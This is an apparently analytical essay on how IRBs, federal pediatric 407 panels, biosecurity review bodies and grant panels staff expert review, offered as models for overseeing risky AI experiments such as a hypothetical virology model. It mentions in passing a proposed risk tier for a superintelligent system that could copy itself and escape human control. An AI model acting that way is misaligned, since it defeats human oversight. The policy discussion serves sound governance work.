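Institutional review boards (IRBs) follow the Common Rule, a policy on human-subjects research that many US agencies share. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020), a board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds, including at least one concerned mainly with science and at least one concerned mainly with nonscientific matters. One member must have no tie to the institution, personally or through an immediate relative. On a five-member board, the other four can all be employees, so an IRB may be no more external than Stanford's ethics panel.

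The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lets an institution's officials block a study that its institutional review board (IRB) has approved, but they cannot approve one that the board has rejected. The board must explain a rejection in writing and let the researcher respond. It can also suspend a study that does not follow its requirements or that causes unexpected serious harm to subjects. For some low-risk studies, the chair or another experienced member can give approval alone, but only the full board can reject one.

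A member with a conflict of interest cannot help review the project, except by providing information the board requests. Under Florida State University's *Conflicting Interests of IRB Members*, such a member stays in the meeting only to answer questions and leaves for the discussion and vote. This exception is useful in a small field, where the one person who understands a method may be the applicant's collaborator. But the other members may be unable to check the answers, so an expert who favors the project can still influence the result.

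An institutional review board may invite outside experts to help with issues beyond its members' expertise, but they cannot vote. The board decides whether it needs such help. The federal rule on conflicts of interest applies only to members, so it does not stop a board from consulting a friend of the applicant, although an institution can set stricter rules.

Denying consultants a vote makes sense because someone recruited for a single case does not know how the board has treated similar studies. But it also lets members ignore or vote against a warning they have not understood.

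### A camera on the crib

*IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* describes a protocol whose hardest questions were about law and privacy. Researchers wanted to put cameras on cribs to study the causes of sudden infant death syndrome. It was unclear whether someone could use AI to identify the people in the recordings, whether a court could use the recordings in a child abuse case, and whether the researchers needed consent from visitors, such as nannies, who might walk into view. The board deferred the study until legal and privacy experts could advise it.

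Some institutions try to find such gaps before the board meets. Under Duke University Health System's *DUHS IRB Use of Consultants* (2023), the chair goes through the draft agenda while choosing who will lead the review of each protocol, and checks whether the board has the necessary scientific expertise, knows the local context and can represent participants who are vulnerable to pressure. If the board lacks any of these, the chair looks for a consultant.

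This check works only if the chair recognises what kind of expertise the study needs. A chair who thought of the crib project as paediatric research might have confirmed that the board had a paediatrician and sought no other expertise. University of Nevada, Reno's *Using Consultants for IRB Reviews* (2026) gives a longer list of reasons to seek help, including a need for knowledge of the research design, participants' beliefs and customs, and local laws, which could prompt a chair to call a lawyer.

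The consultant would then advise on the facts and leave the judgement to the members. In the crib study, a privacy lawyer could explain when a judge might order the researchers to hand over a recording. The members would decide whether it was reasonable to ask families to accept that risk, and what the consent form should tell them. For the virology project, a specialist could likewise estimate what the volunteers might learn from the modified model, and the board would decide whether the planned screening was strict enough.

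### How often boards ask for help

American boards seem to use outside experts rarely. Serpico, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts*, surveyed IRBs across the United States. Of the respondents, 55.4% said their institution's board used outside experts. Among boards that did, 95% used them occasionally each year but less than once a month. Respondents most often wanted scientific expertise that no current member had (69.6%). Of those whose boards had used outside experts, 91.5% reported a positive effect on the review.

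Only 18.4% of those approached responded, and boards interested in outside expertise may have been more likely to do so. The high approval rate also comes from the people who sought the advice, and it does not measure how often a consultant changed a decision or protected a participant. There was little earlier research for comparison. In a separate review, Serpico and colleagues found no published study focused mainly on how IRBs use outside experts, although a US Surgeon General's statement had allowed institutions to use consultants as early as 1966.

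The most common way boards in the survey found outside experts, which 83.3% reported, was to turn to someone they already knew. In effect, many boards have an informal pool of reviewers. This is quick, and the board gets a person whose judgement it trusts. But a familiar expert may share the members' assumptions or know the applicant. The method also works worst in a new field, where the board most needs help and is least likely to know anyone.

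Boards may also avoid asking for help because they worry that it will make them look badly composed, says Kimberley Serpico, who helps run the IRB at Harvard's school of public health, in Relias Media's *IRBs May Need to Seek Outside Expertise; More Data Are Needed*. That would be an unfair criticism. Rodney Hicks of Western University says in the same article that his institution has 400 scientists but only 11 IRB members. His board consulted outsiders when several researchers wanted to reuse stored biological samples from people who had never agreed to further studies. A rule that certain subjects always require a consultant would spare boards the embarrassment of admitting a gap in their expertise.

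Boards are likely to need outside experts for AI research. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* examined 38 articles, 21 of which dealt with scientific expertise. Only a minority reported that boards generally lacked the range of expertise they needed, but many described problems in less familiar or more complex areas, including data science and new technologies.

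A board that repeatedly lacks the same expertise can recruit a member who has it instead of a consultant. *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* (Kusterbeck, 2026) reports that Virginia Commonwealth University reviews its roster every year. Recruiting a member makes sense for a subject that comes up every month, but a board might do better to consult a neurosurgeon for an occasional study of brain implants.

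Ethics committees can use consultants routinely. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Tropical Medicine at Mahidol University in Thailand had 28 members on two panels and still brought in outside reviewers for about four studies a month. Nearly all the American boards in the survey used consultants far less often. This is only one committee, but it suggests that having more members does not remove the need for outside help.

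Some boards get their expertise from the applicants. In *Researchers’ Experiences with IRB Oversight of Psychedelic Research*, five researchers explicitly said that they were responsible for educating the IRB about psychedelics. One said of the board, "I think they're learning from us." Applicants should explain their field, which they may know better than anyone else, but a board that relies on them learns about a study's dangers from the people who want permission to run it. A board reviewing AI experiments would also be tempted to rely on the applicants, because they might be the only people nearby who understood the model.

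### Studies of children that need federal approval

HHS regulations let an IRB approve three categories of research on children. The first involves no more than minimal risk. The second involves greater risk but could directly benefit the children who take part. The third involves slightly more than minimal risk and is unlikely to benefit the children, but should produce vital knowledge about their disorder or condition.

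If a study fits none of these categories, the board can refer it to HHS for a "407 review", named after section 46.407 of the regulations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a nearly identical rule, 21 CFR 50.54, for the studies it regulates.

Before referring a study, the board must find that the study offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. HHS (2005) also expects the board to settle everything it can, including the wording of the consent forms, so that the experts can concentrate on the question the board could not answer. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) then checks the referral and may ask for more information or tell the board to reconsider whether one of the ordinary categories applies.

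If OHRP accepts the case, it recruits a panel for that protocol alone. The members come from relevant fields, such as medicine, ethics, education and law, and include child advocates. OHRP screens candidates for conflicts of interest and warns them that it will publish their names and opinions.

The public can read the protocol, the consent documents, and relevant parts of the grant application and the IRB's minutes. People can usually comment for 60 days in total. The panel meets in public at least four weeks after the notice appears. Each member then writes a separate recommendation that the study proceed, proceed with changes, or not proceed.

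OHRP has 90 days from the meeting to develop its own recommendation. The Assistant Secretary for Health, acting for the head of HHS, makes the final decision. If the decision requires changes, the researcher revises the study, the IRB reviews it again and OHRP confirms that it can start. Even with the minimum notice, almost four months pass between the announcement and OHRP's deadline.

OHRP asks the institution, the IRB and the lead researcher for permission to publish the study's documents. Without that permission, the public may have too little information to comment on, and the research cannot proceed with HHS support. AI companies have had much more freedom to withhold information, since no rule required Anthropic to stop work when it redacted METR's evidence.

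Public comment would be a poor fit for the virology experiment, because publishing the protocol could show readers how to repeat it. A funder could instead make full disclosure to a small group with security clearance or confidentiality agreements a condition of the grant. The review would then miss comments from people the organiser had not thought to invite.

### The smallpox vaccine trial

Relias Media's *Committee looking at 407 review process* describes an early referral concerning Dryvax, an old smallpox vaccine. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the United States was preparing for war with Iraq and feared bioterrorism, researchers proposed giving the vaccine to 40 children aged two to five in Los Angeles and Cincinnati to study its dose, potency and safety.

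Doctors knew the vaccine's risks well because they had routinely given it to children decades earlier. The benefit was much harder to judge because it depended on the chance that someone would bring smallpox into the country. A vaccinated child might gain some protection if that chance was high, but would face the side effects for almost no benefit if it was low.

Two IRBs decided that the risk was acceptable and that the children might benefit directly. A third disagreed and asked for a 407 review. National experts submitted opinions, which appeared on the internet. Ernest Prentice, who chaired the HHS secretary's advisory committee on human research protection, said that the resulting public scrutiny led to the trial being canceled. If so, the case is weak evidence of how closely HHS follows its experts' advice.

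Reviewing the trial required security expertise, which is also important for high-risk AI. A paediatrician could describe the vaccine's side effects but not estimate the likelihood of a biological attack. The regulations list science, medicine, education, ethics and law as examples of relevant disciplines, but not security. A panel on the virology project would have the same problem if its members were experts on viruses and language models but knew nothing about the people who might misuse them.

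Celia Fisher, who co-chaired the advisory committee's group on research with children, thought the third board had been right to refer the trial. Such referrals had been extremely rare before 2000 and then became more common. Her main criticism was that some boards sent other protocols to OHRP because they did not know what else to do with them, without explaining why the study did not fit the ordinary categories or why they considered it ethical. She feared the process would become a "wastepaper basket" for whatever boards did not want to handle.

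She also warned that if referral was too difficult, a board might avoid it by rejecting important research or by putting a risky study in a category where it did not belong. HHS's 2005 guidance helps with the first complaint because it lists the findings and documents that a board must supply. It helps less with the second, because referral still means months of waiting and a public meeting for the researchers. Any scheme that sends only the riskiest AI experiments to a higher body would give local reviewers a similar reason to understate an experiment's risk.

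### Temporary panels at HHS and a mixed committee at the FDA

The FDA handles its referrals through the Pediatric Ethics Subcommittee of its standing Pediatric Advisory Committee. The subcommittee's membership changes with the case. Under FDA (2006), it must include at least two members of the advisory committee, along with outsiders who have expertise relevant to the study, usually including a statistician and a patient advocate or community representative. There is no limit on the number of outsiders. The subcommittee votes, the advisory committee votes on its recommendation, and the FDA Commissioner makes the final decision. The FDA projected that the process would take about six months, or longer for complex cases.

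In the draft guidance *Research Involving Children as Subjects and Not Otherwise Approvable by an IRB* (FDA, 2023), the FDA and OHRP described a revised process in which the FDA's two groups would meet together instead of one after the other. The table compares the two agencies' procedures in that draft.

| | HHS panel | FDA committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts and child advocates whom OHRP chooses for the study | The advisory committee and its ethics subcommittee, with extra experts for the study |
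| Form of advice | A signed opinion from each member | A vote |
| Confidentiality | Each member signs an agreement | Members have the same duties as other government employees |
| Public comment after the meeting | 30 days | 24 hours |
| Final decision | Assistant Secretary for Health | FDA Commissioner |
| Target for announcing the decision | 90 days after the meeting | 90 days after the meeting |

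When a study falls under both sets of rules, the FDA's committee advises both agencies. The Commissioner decides first and the Assistant Secretary second.

The HHS method makes disagreement easier to see, because a reader of six signed opinions can tell whether two members objected for the same reason, and each member is accountable for their own view. The FDA's vote gives the decision-maker a clearer answer, and the published transcript preserves some of the argument. For a high-risk AI experiment, separate opinions seem better, because one specialist may notice a danger that the rest of the panel misses. The organiser could share the opinions only with the decision-maker if publishing them would expose the reviewers to pressure or reveal dangerous information.

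A standing committee saves little time here. According to the draft, the FDA generally needs at least eight to ten weeks between accepting a referral and holding the meeting, because it has to publish a notice and prepare the documents, and having members ready shortens neither task. With the 90-day target for a decision, the total is about five months. It could be longer if the FDA did not call a special meeting, since the advisory committee meets only about twice a year. A funder that wanted a quick review of an AI experiment would save more time by cutting these steps than by keeping a list of experts.

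The draft also lets both agencies rely on the earlier experts' review if a new study closely resembles one they have already allowed. They must still publish the new study and take comments, and they may hold another meeting in response. The agencies expect to rely on earlier reviews only rarely, but the provision shows how an organiser that recruits new people each time can remain fairly consistent if it keeps good records and gives them to the next panel.

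### Local panels for privately funded research

HHS does not convene a panel for research that it neither conducts nor supports. When such research is privately funded, HHS's 2005 guidance recommends that the institution consider convening independent experts and letting the local community comment.

The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) has written this into its own rules, which apply to studies that are also outside FDA regulation. Under UNMC's *Local 407 Panel Review of Pediatric Research* (2018), the IRB must first decide by a two-thirds majority that a study qualifies. A panel with at least five voting members then reviews the study. At least two members work in a relevant discipline, and at least one of these must come from outside the institution. At least two others have general experience in paediatrics and, if possible, attended the IRB meeting that discussed the protocol.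 Another is a non-scientist. An IRB chair leads the meeting without voting.

If no suitable specialist is available locally, the chair finds a consultant elsewhere to answer questions in writing. The panel makes its recommendation by simple majority. The study then returns to the full IRB, which can approve it only by a two-thirds majority.

This process is easier to arrange than a federal review, and the two-thirds rule offers some protection against a careless approval. But the process is much less independent, because the institution chooses the panel, some panellists may have already discussed the study, and the IRB makes the final decision on a case it could not approve under the ordinary rules. The policy does not mention public comment. A company or university that set up its own panel for dangerous AI experiments would probably end up with a similar process, because the people who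 know the case best are usually insiders.

### One board for many sites, and boards for hire

The smallpox trial also shows that IRBs can reach different conclusions about the same protocol. One of the three boards disagreed with the other two about the risk and benefit. The case was unusually uncertain, so it doesn't show how often boards disagree. Fisher blamed the disagreement on unclear guidelines, which each board had to interpret for itself.

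Since that trial, the Common Rule has changed so that US institutions taking part in the same study must generally rely on a single IRB. This spares researchers from having to satisfy several boards with conflicting demands, but it also hides disagreements like these, because no second or third board gives an opinion. If one of the first two boards had been the only one to review the smallpox trial, HHS might never have heard of it.

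The choice of board therefore matters more. Under the Common Rule, the federal agency supporting the research either picks the board or decides whether to accept the one the lead institution proposes. The agency's power resembles the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The agency can refuse a board that seems too lenient, but an institution that proposes the board still makes the initial choice.

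Some institutions and sponsors use commercial IRBs. *Mind the gap*, an article on research with brain implants, notes that university boards concentrate on their own institution's studies, while commercial boards review studies from many institutions and may have specialised staff. A commercial board might review enough brain implant studies to keep a neurosurgeon on its roster, whereas a university board would have to find one for each study. A commercial board might also review enough AI experiments to keep an AI specialist.

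A commercial board has a conflict of interest because it is paid by a client who wants the study to go ahead. It may lose the next contract if it is stricter or slower than its competitors. The federal rule excludes individual members who have a conflicting interest in a project, but it contains nothing about the board's own income. Even if every member had a fixed salary and no shares in the sponsor, the business would still depend on keeping the client happy. A university board has a milder conflict, because its employer benefits from the grants that researchers bring in.

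Reputation gives a board a reason to reject dangerous studies, because approving a disastrous one could lose it far more than one contract. But a client notices a rejection at once, while the harm from a bad approval may not be visible for years. This is especially a problem for experiments like the virology project, because nobody might ever trace a weapon back to the stolen model.

### Using the model for AI experiments

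An ordinary IRB could not do the virology funder's job, even with excellent consultants. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they are responsible for, and misuse of the findings is one such effect.

The rule also treats benefits and harms unequally. A board weighs the risks to subjects against any benefit to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. The virology group could therefore argue that governments need to know how much a modified model helps novices, and the board could count this in the project's favour, but it could not consider the possibility that criminals would use the same knowledge. This restriction does little damage in most medical research, and it stops boards from blocking studies because members dislike their political implications. However,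 it also excludes the main reason for reviewing dual-use research.

An IRB's structure is a more useful model for funders than its scope. A funder could combine a small committee with outside specialists, as an IRB does, and give the committee a veto. It would need to define the consultant's role more carefully than the Common Rule does. When the danger is technical, a committee that overrules its only virologist should at least have to explain why in writing. The funder should also apply its conflict-of-interest rules to consultants, who may have more influence over a technical case than any voting member.

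One proposal for an "IRB for AIs" instead focuses mainly on how researchers treat AI systems, in case those systems have interests that matter morally, and to a lesser extent on keeping future systems willing to make deals with people. Researchers might, for example, monitor a model for signs of distress or avoid deceiving it about offers, but these rules would not stop someone from stealing the virology model.

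*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) comes much closer to what the funder needs. It proposes local committees that would review AI research before it starts for risks to people, animals, the environment and national security. Each would have at least seven members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including one from outside the institution. They would judge the risk of harm and leave methods and feasibility to others. Applicants would have to describe their security measures, their plans for publishing the results and any dual use.

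Jordan borrows most of this design from biosafety committees, which sort experiments by risk. She argues that vague definitions of risk have led IRBs to make very different demands, so she proposes four risk groups for AI. These range from programs that predict how well someone will play a game to a superintelligent system that could copy itself and escape human control. Projects in the top two groups could go to a federal committee, much as IRBs refer difficult studies of children to HHS.

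The categories would need work before anyone could use them. They depend mainly on how far a system could interfere with people's decisions, abilities and welfare, and on whether countermeasures exist. The virology model might not impair its user's judgement but could still help them hurt thousands of others. It would fit better under Jordan's separate provision for dual-use research, which she would prefer the federal committee to handle. She would also exempt researchers who buy a commercial AI system to study its characteristics. Read literally, that exemption could let a team test such a system for weapons-related skills without any review.

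Staffing AI committees would be even harder. Jordan counted 11,913 registered IRBs in September 2019. Even 100 of the seven-member AI committees she proposes would need 700 people, and the field already has too few evaluators. Most local committees would have plenty of programmers but nobody who had studied how people misuse models. They would have to share consultants or send their hardest cases to the federal committee, which would need enough specialists to answer before the experiment became obsolete.

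## Review committees for dual-use biology

Institutional review boards protect the people who take part in a study, but dual-use biology can also harm people with no connection to the research, for example if a virus escapes from a laboratory or someone copies a method for making it more contagious. The US government has tried reviewing such work through a committee that met in public, then through a group whose members it did not name, with local panels at universities sharing the job. In July 2026 it announced a single national review body, which does not yet seem to be operating.

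Confidentiality is also harder than in most medical research, because the application itself may be an information hazard. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a RAND working paper, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 using methods from scientific journals. The programme never led to a large-scale release. A grant application could be more useful to such a group than a journal article, because nobody has yet decided which details are safe to publish.

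### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms called for a voluntary moratorium on some of their experiments. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, concluded that the work should continue under strict guidelines. In the same period, NIH set up a standing committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). It later reviewed trials of gene transfer, in which doctors put genetic material into patients, and discussed some of the trial plans in public.

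The committee gained power after Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager, died in a gene-transfer trial in 1999, according to the medical writer Melinda Young. But by 2014, when the Institute of Medicine published *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research*, the committee could only advise. The institute's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) examined whether the committee still needed to review individual trials and, if so, how NIH should choose them.

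NIH (2016) adopted the institute's recommendations and changed the criteria for in-depth public review. From then on, a trial generally went to the committee only if a local board asked for help and the trial posed an unusual risk, for example because it used a gene delivery method that had never been tried in people.

In April 2019 NIH ended the reviews of individual trials altogether. One reason it gave was that researchers were already reporting much of the same information to other regulators (NIH, 2019). Officials also argued that existing rules now dealt with safety, and that the FDA, institutional review boards and institutional biosafety committees had overlapping duties. A biosafety committee checks its own institution's work with hazardous biological material.

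NIH also wanted to bring the committee closer to its original role, which it described as "a transparent forum" for discussing new biotechnologies. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and gave it the job of advising the NIH director on broad scientific, safety and ethical questions.

Duplication is a good argument against a fourth review of a familiar kind of trial, but a weaker one when the trial uses a new technique. The 2016 criteria had already confined the committee mostly to trials of new techniques, so the 2019 decision ended the reviews least likely to repeat someone else's work. PRIM&R, a research ethics association, supported removing redundant rules but objected to changing the committee's mandate, because the government had created the committee to deal with unknown risks as well as known ones.

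Local boards took over the initial assessment of risks and benefits. According to Relias Media's *What You Don’t Know About NIH RAC Review Changes Could Hurt*, the boards would need experts for this. NIH also closed its national database of gene-transfer studies, which probably made it harder for local boards to learn from similar trials elsewhere.

### A closed group for dangerous pathogens

Gene transfer mostly endangers the patient who receives it. In 2011, researchers in the United States and the Netherlands caused a different kind of alarm by engineering mutant forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus. The RAC reviewed gene-transfer trials in public, but reviewing a plan for the H5N1 work that way might have spread the method.

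In 2017, HHS introduced the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework to review experiments likely to create or use "enhanced" pathogens, which researchers had made more contagious or more harmful and which might cause a pandemic. The agency that wanted to fund a proposal, usually NIH, had to identify it as covered and refer it to a review group inside HHS, so the group would see a dangerous proposal only if that agency recognised the danger. The group gave its advice, and the agency made the final decision.

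HHS did not name the reviewers. Critics objected that outsiders could not tell whether they understood the experiments or had conflicts of interest. For example, a virologist who did similar work might want to keep such work eligible for funding. HHS could check for such interests privately, but the public could not judge how well it did so.

If reviewers' names are public, a foreign intelligence service might approach someone who has read a dangerous method, and people angry about the research might threaten reviewers. Reviewers may also be more candid if applicants cannot identify them. But most of these concerns are about who reviewed which proposal, and HHS could have published a list of members while keeping their assignments secret. A standing pool makes this easier, because if an organiser recruits one expert on bat coronaviruses for a single case, publishing the name reveals the subject.

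The case for keeping the proposals themselves secret is stronger, since they can contain hazardous information. Even so, a funder can report, without revealing any methods, how many proposals it sent for review and how many it approved.

In 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert group that advises the US government, criticised P3CO and related policies. According to the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, the board found that the policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant research, failed to engage researchers in time and were not very transparent. It recommended reviewing more kinds of research, using consistent definitions, and publishing clearer guidance faster. The RAND paper attributes the small number of reviews to a slow and opaque process, but the narrow definition of what needed review probably contributed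 too.

The board's history suggests that a standing pool of experts achieves little if nobody is required to consult it. The same paper relays an argument by Snyder and colleagues that the board was originally meant to provide technical help on difficult dual-use experiments whenever someone needed it. The government rarely consulted it, and it has not offered this help since the H5N1 controversy of 2012.

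### Local reviewers and the 2024 policy

Universities already had local panels for dual-use research. Under a policy that NIH put into effect in 2015, an institution's "review entity" helped determine whether a project's results could be misused to cause serious harm. In May 2024, the federal government published a broader policy that covered both dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the new policy "vastly" expanded the agents and experiments that needed review and placed substantial new burdens on institutions.

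Under NIH's plan for applying the policy, researchers would flag projects that might fall into either category. If NIH was interested in funding one and asked for the paperwork, the researcher would work with the local review entity to decide whether the project belonged in either category. The institution would then send the assessment to NIH.

This arrangement partly met the board's demand for wider review. A local panel can also talk to researchers early and inspect their laboratories. But its members are the applicant's colleagues, as at Stanford. At a small university, the applicant may also be the only person who understands a particular virus.

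NIH barely used the new system. The policy took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. On May 7, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's instructions for applying the policy and barred new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways.

In June, NIH went further in its *Implementation Update* (2025). The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. NIH would suspend its other support for such research at least until the government had a new policy. According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, the executive order allowed 120 days to write that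 policy. The government took more than 14 months.

The suspensions show how a broad category can include the wrong research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that they affected 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended antibody research had no direct connection with a pathogen. Specialists could probably have cleared some of these projects quickly, but the government had not yet set up a group to do so.

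### The national review body announced in July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the P3CO guidance. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen. A project that could produce one of these outcomes must go to an "independent third-party review body" before an agency can fund it.

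The table follows such a proposal through the process.

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the application | Lead researcher | States in writing whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Before the application, if it might be | Researcher and local review entity | Write an initial analysis of risks and benefits |
| While the agency is considering funding | Funding agency | Checks the researcher's statement and looks for projects that researchers failed to flag |
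| Before national review | Researcher and local review entity | Write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks |
| National review | Independent review body | Makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable |
| Funding decision | Funding agency | Decides whether to fund the project and sets conditions |
| During the research | Local review entity | Checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan |

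A local review entity needs at least five members who know enough biology to assess the work. They cannot have a conflict of interest in research they review, and the institution may ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements, as some AI companies ask of their assessors. But they write the risk assessment with the applicant, so the national body will depend on a document the applicant helped to prepare.

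The national body is a standing committee that must include experts in cybersecurity, law enforcement, ethics, medicine and public health as well as virology. It can decide that it needs experts in other fields, and intelligence and defence agencies can share relevant information with it. Its members could therefore consider both how dangerous a pathogen is and who might steal it.

The body's independence is less clear. The funding agencies set it up, and some of its members will be government officials. The agencies also make the final decision, as they did under P3CO. The body is separate from the researchers and their universities, but an agency that wants to fund a project still has some influence over who reviews it.

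The policy is much more open about reviewers than P3CO was. The body must provide its members' names and confirm they have no conflicts of interest, although the policy does not specify who receives the names. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, calls the body "public-facing", which suggests the names will be public. The body must also report annually on its recommendations, without releasing information that could endanger national security or reveal business secrets.

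Local biosafety committees already work with similar openness. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, notes that NIH planned to publish these committees' membership lists from June 2025 and expected institutions to post the minutes of their meetings. NIH (2026) describes a draft policy that would have institutions keep current membership lists on their own websites. Some of these committees review hazardous work, so naming reviewers is possible, though members of a national body that sees the most dangerous plans may need more protection.

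#### What the reviewers have to decide

The body's main task is to ensure that a proposal does not fall into the banned category. Two competent panels could disagree about the same experiment, because reviewers have to judge whether an outcome is likely enough and whether the harm could be serious enough. According to a footnote, they should also weigh any contribution to new medical treatments against that harm.

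Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was intended to discourage infectious disease research as a whole. A permanent body could make the rules more predictable by publishing its reasons, without dangerous details, so that researchers learn what it considers acceptable.

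An agency head can request a faster review for a public health or agricultural emergency, or for research critical to national security. The faster review should take no more than 30 days, which would be hard to achieve if the government had to recruit and vet every reviewer after the request arrived.

#### The rules in force in late 2026

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept suspended projects on hold until NIH had its own requirements. The government must also establish the review body before lifting the wider suspension. The body was due by October 18, 90 days after July 20. There seems to be no public announcement of its creation or membership.

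Guidance for universities also appears to be late. The policy sets a deadline of 120 days in one place and 180 days in another, so the date is either November 17, 2026, or January 16, 2027. NIH uses the earlier deadline, but in late November Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as a future change and told researchers to watch for guidance. In practice, researchers face a funding ban and a pause, apparently without the review meant to separate acceptable projects from banned ones. Some researchers have been waiting since June 2025.

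The delay is unsurprising, given how long the EU took to set up its scientific panel. But it would have been better to assemble the reviewers before suspending the research, or at least to recruit a temporary group to check the 40 projects.

### NTI's guidance for research funders

*Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* offers funders a way to use fewer reviewers. As at Stanford, the risk review covers only proposals that the funder has already shortlisted on scientific merit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wrote the guidance for the International Bio Funders' Compact, a group of funders committed to safer biological research. Outside experts, including Lipsitch, helped.

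The funder first does a rapid screening to check whether a proposal involves a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic, a modification that could enable an agent to cause large-scale harm, or an agent whose potential for such harm is unknown. If any of these applies, the funder assesses the proposal in detail. Otherwise, the proposal goes through ordinary safety and ethics checks.

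In that assessment, the funder estimates how much harm could result and how likely it is. Experiments that release infectious particles into the air are riskier, and the institution's safety record matters too. The funder also asks whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether spending the money elsewhere, such as on developing a vaccine, could bring the same public health benefit. Research that could cause widespread harm should proceed only if the applicants can show that they will work safely, have minimised the remaining risk, expect substantial benefits soon and have no safer alternative.

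The last step is to reduce the risks of projects the funder still wants to support. Applicants need a plan for deciding what to publish, and another for pausing work and notifying the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. If they cannot control a critical risk, the funder should not support the work.

The guidance is much more specific about the questions than about who should answer them. It suggests that funders consider consulting safety officers, biosafety committees, public health authorities or people living near a field site. It does not require an external reviewer or set rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest. A funder with no biologists on staff would still need to find some for the detailed assessment.

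#### How screening saves reviewers' time

If a funder shortlists 200 proposals a year and a full review takes three specialists one day each, reviewing them all would take 600 specialist days. If trained staff screen the proposals and flag ten for full review, the total falls to 30. The funder could then afford to pay the specialists properly, and a small standing pool might handle most of the work.

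The time saved depends on the screening questions. Staff can easily apply a list of named pathogens, but it will miss new or modified ones. A broad question about possible harm can catch new dangers, but staff may need a specialist to answer it, or may flag so many proposals that they save little time. NTI uses both a list of examples and broader descriptions of dangerous work. The US policy no longer uses a list and relies on definitions, so screening requires more expertise at the start.

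Someone also has to check the proposals that pass. In the invented case, sending a random tenth of the other 190 proposals to the same specialists would add 57 days, for a total of 87, still far below 600. The funder would also learn how often its staff miss something. Under the U.S. Government policy, the national body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work raises no concern. Even at that maximum, a random audit would have only a one in four chance of catching a given false statement. Researchers who make one can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, which should discourage lying but will not help those who honestly fail to see a danger.

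#### Research done entirely on computers

NTI's first screening question is whether a project takes place entirely on computers. In September 2026, NTI was still developing its instructions for such projects and told funders to use their own guidelines or someone else's in the meantime. It was also preparing a separate framework for AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, such as new organisms or synthesised genetic sequences.

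The US policy leaves much the same gap. It applies to proposals that include plans to make or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign organisation or person of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will instead monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The virology application in the invented example would create a model but no virus, so it could probably go ahead without the national body seeing it.

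RAND's framework suits that application better because it covers hazardous information, including from AI research in biology. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher states on a first form whether the project is likely to produce an information hazard. The form ends there unless the answer is yes, which leads to further questions and a review by the organisation's leaders, who can call in independent reviewers. The researcher completes a second form within eight weeks of starting work and repeats both forms at the end of the project. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales to decide whether to continue the work, limit publication or stop.

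Repeating the assessment is useful for AI experiments because the virology group might not know how much its model helps novices until the first volunteers have used it. But the process still begins with the researcher's own answer. A funder could reduce this weakness by having a virologist and a specialist in AI testing check every proposal to train a model on dangerous biological data, whatever the applicant answered.

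## Permanent and temporary reviewers in grant funding

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, awards most of its money on the advice of panels that combine members on fixed terms with temporary reviewers. The panels judge scientific merit rather than danger, but their tens of thousands of decisions have let researchers measure whether the benefits of a reviewer's expertise outweigh the harms of any favouritism that comes with it. The economist Danielle Li concluded in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) that at NIH the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

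### How a study section works

NIH calls these panels study sections. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft of the same research, describes how they worked at the time. Most applications went to one of about 180 standing sections, each with its own theme. A section met three times a year and considered 40 to 80 applications each time. It typically had 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary reviewers whom NIH called in as needed.

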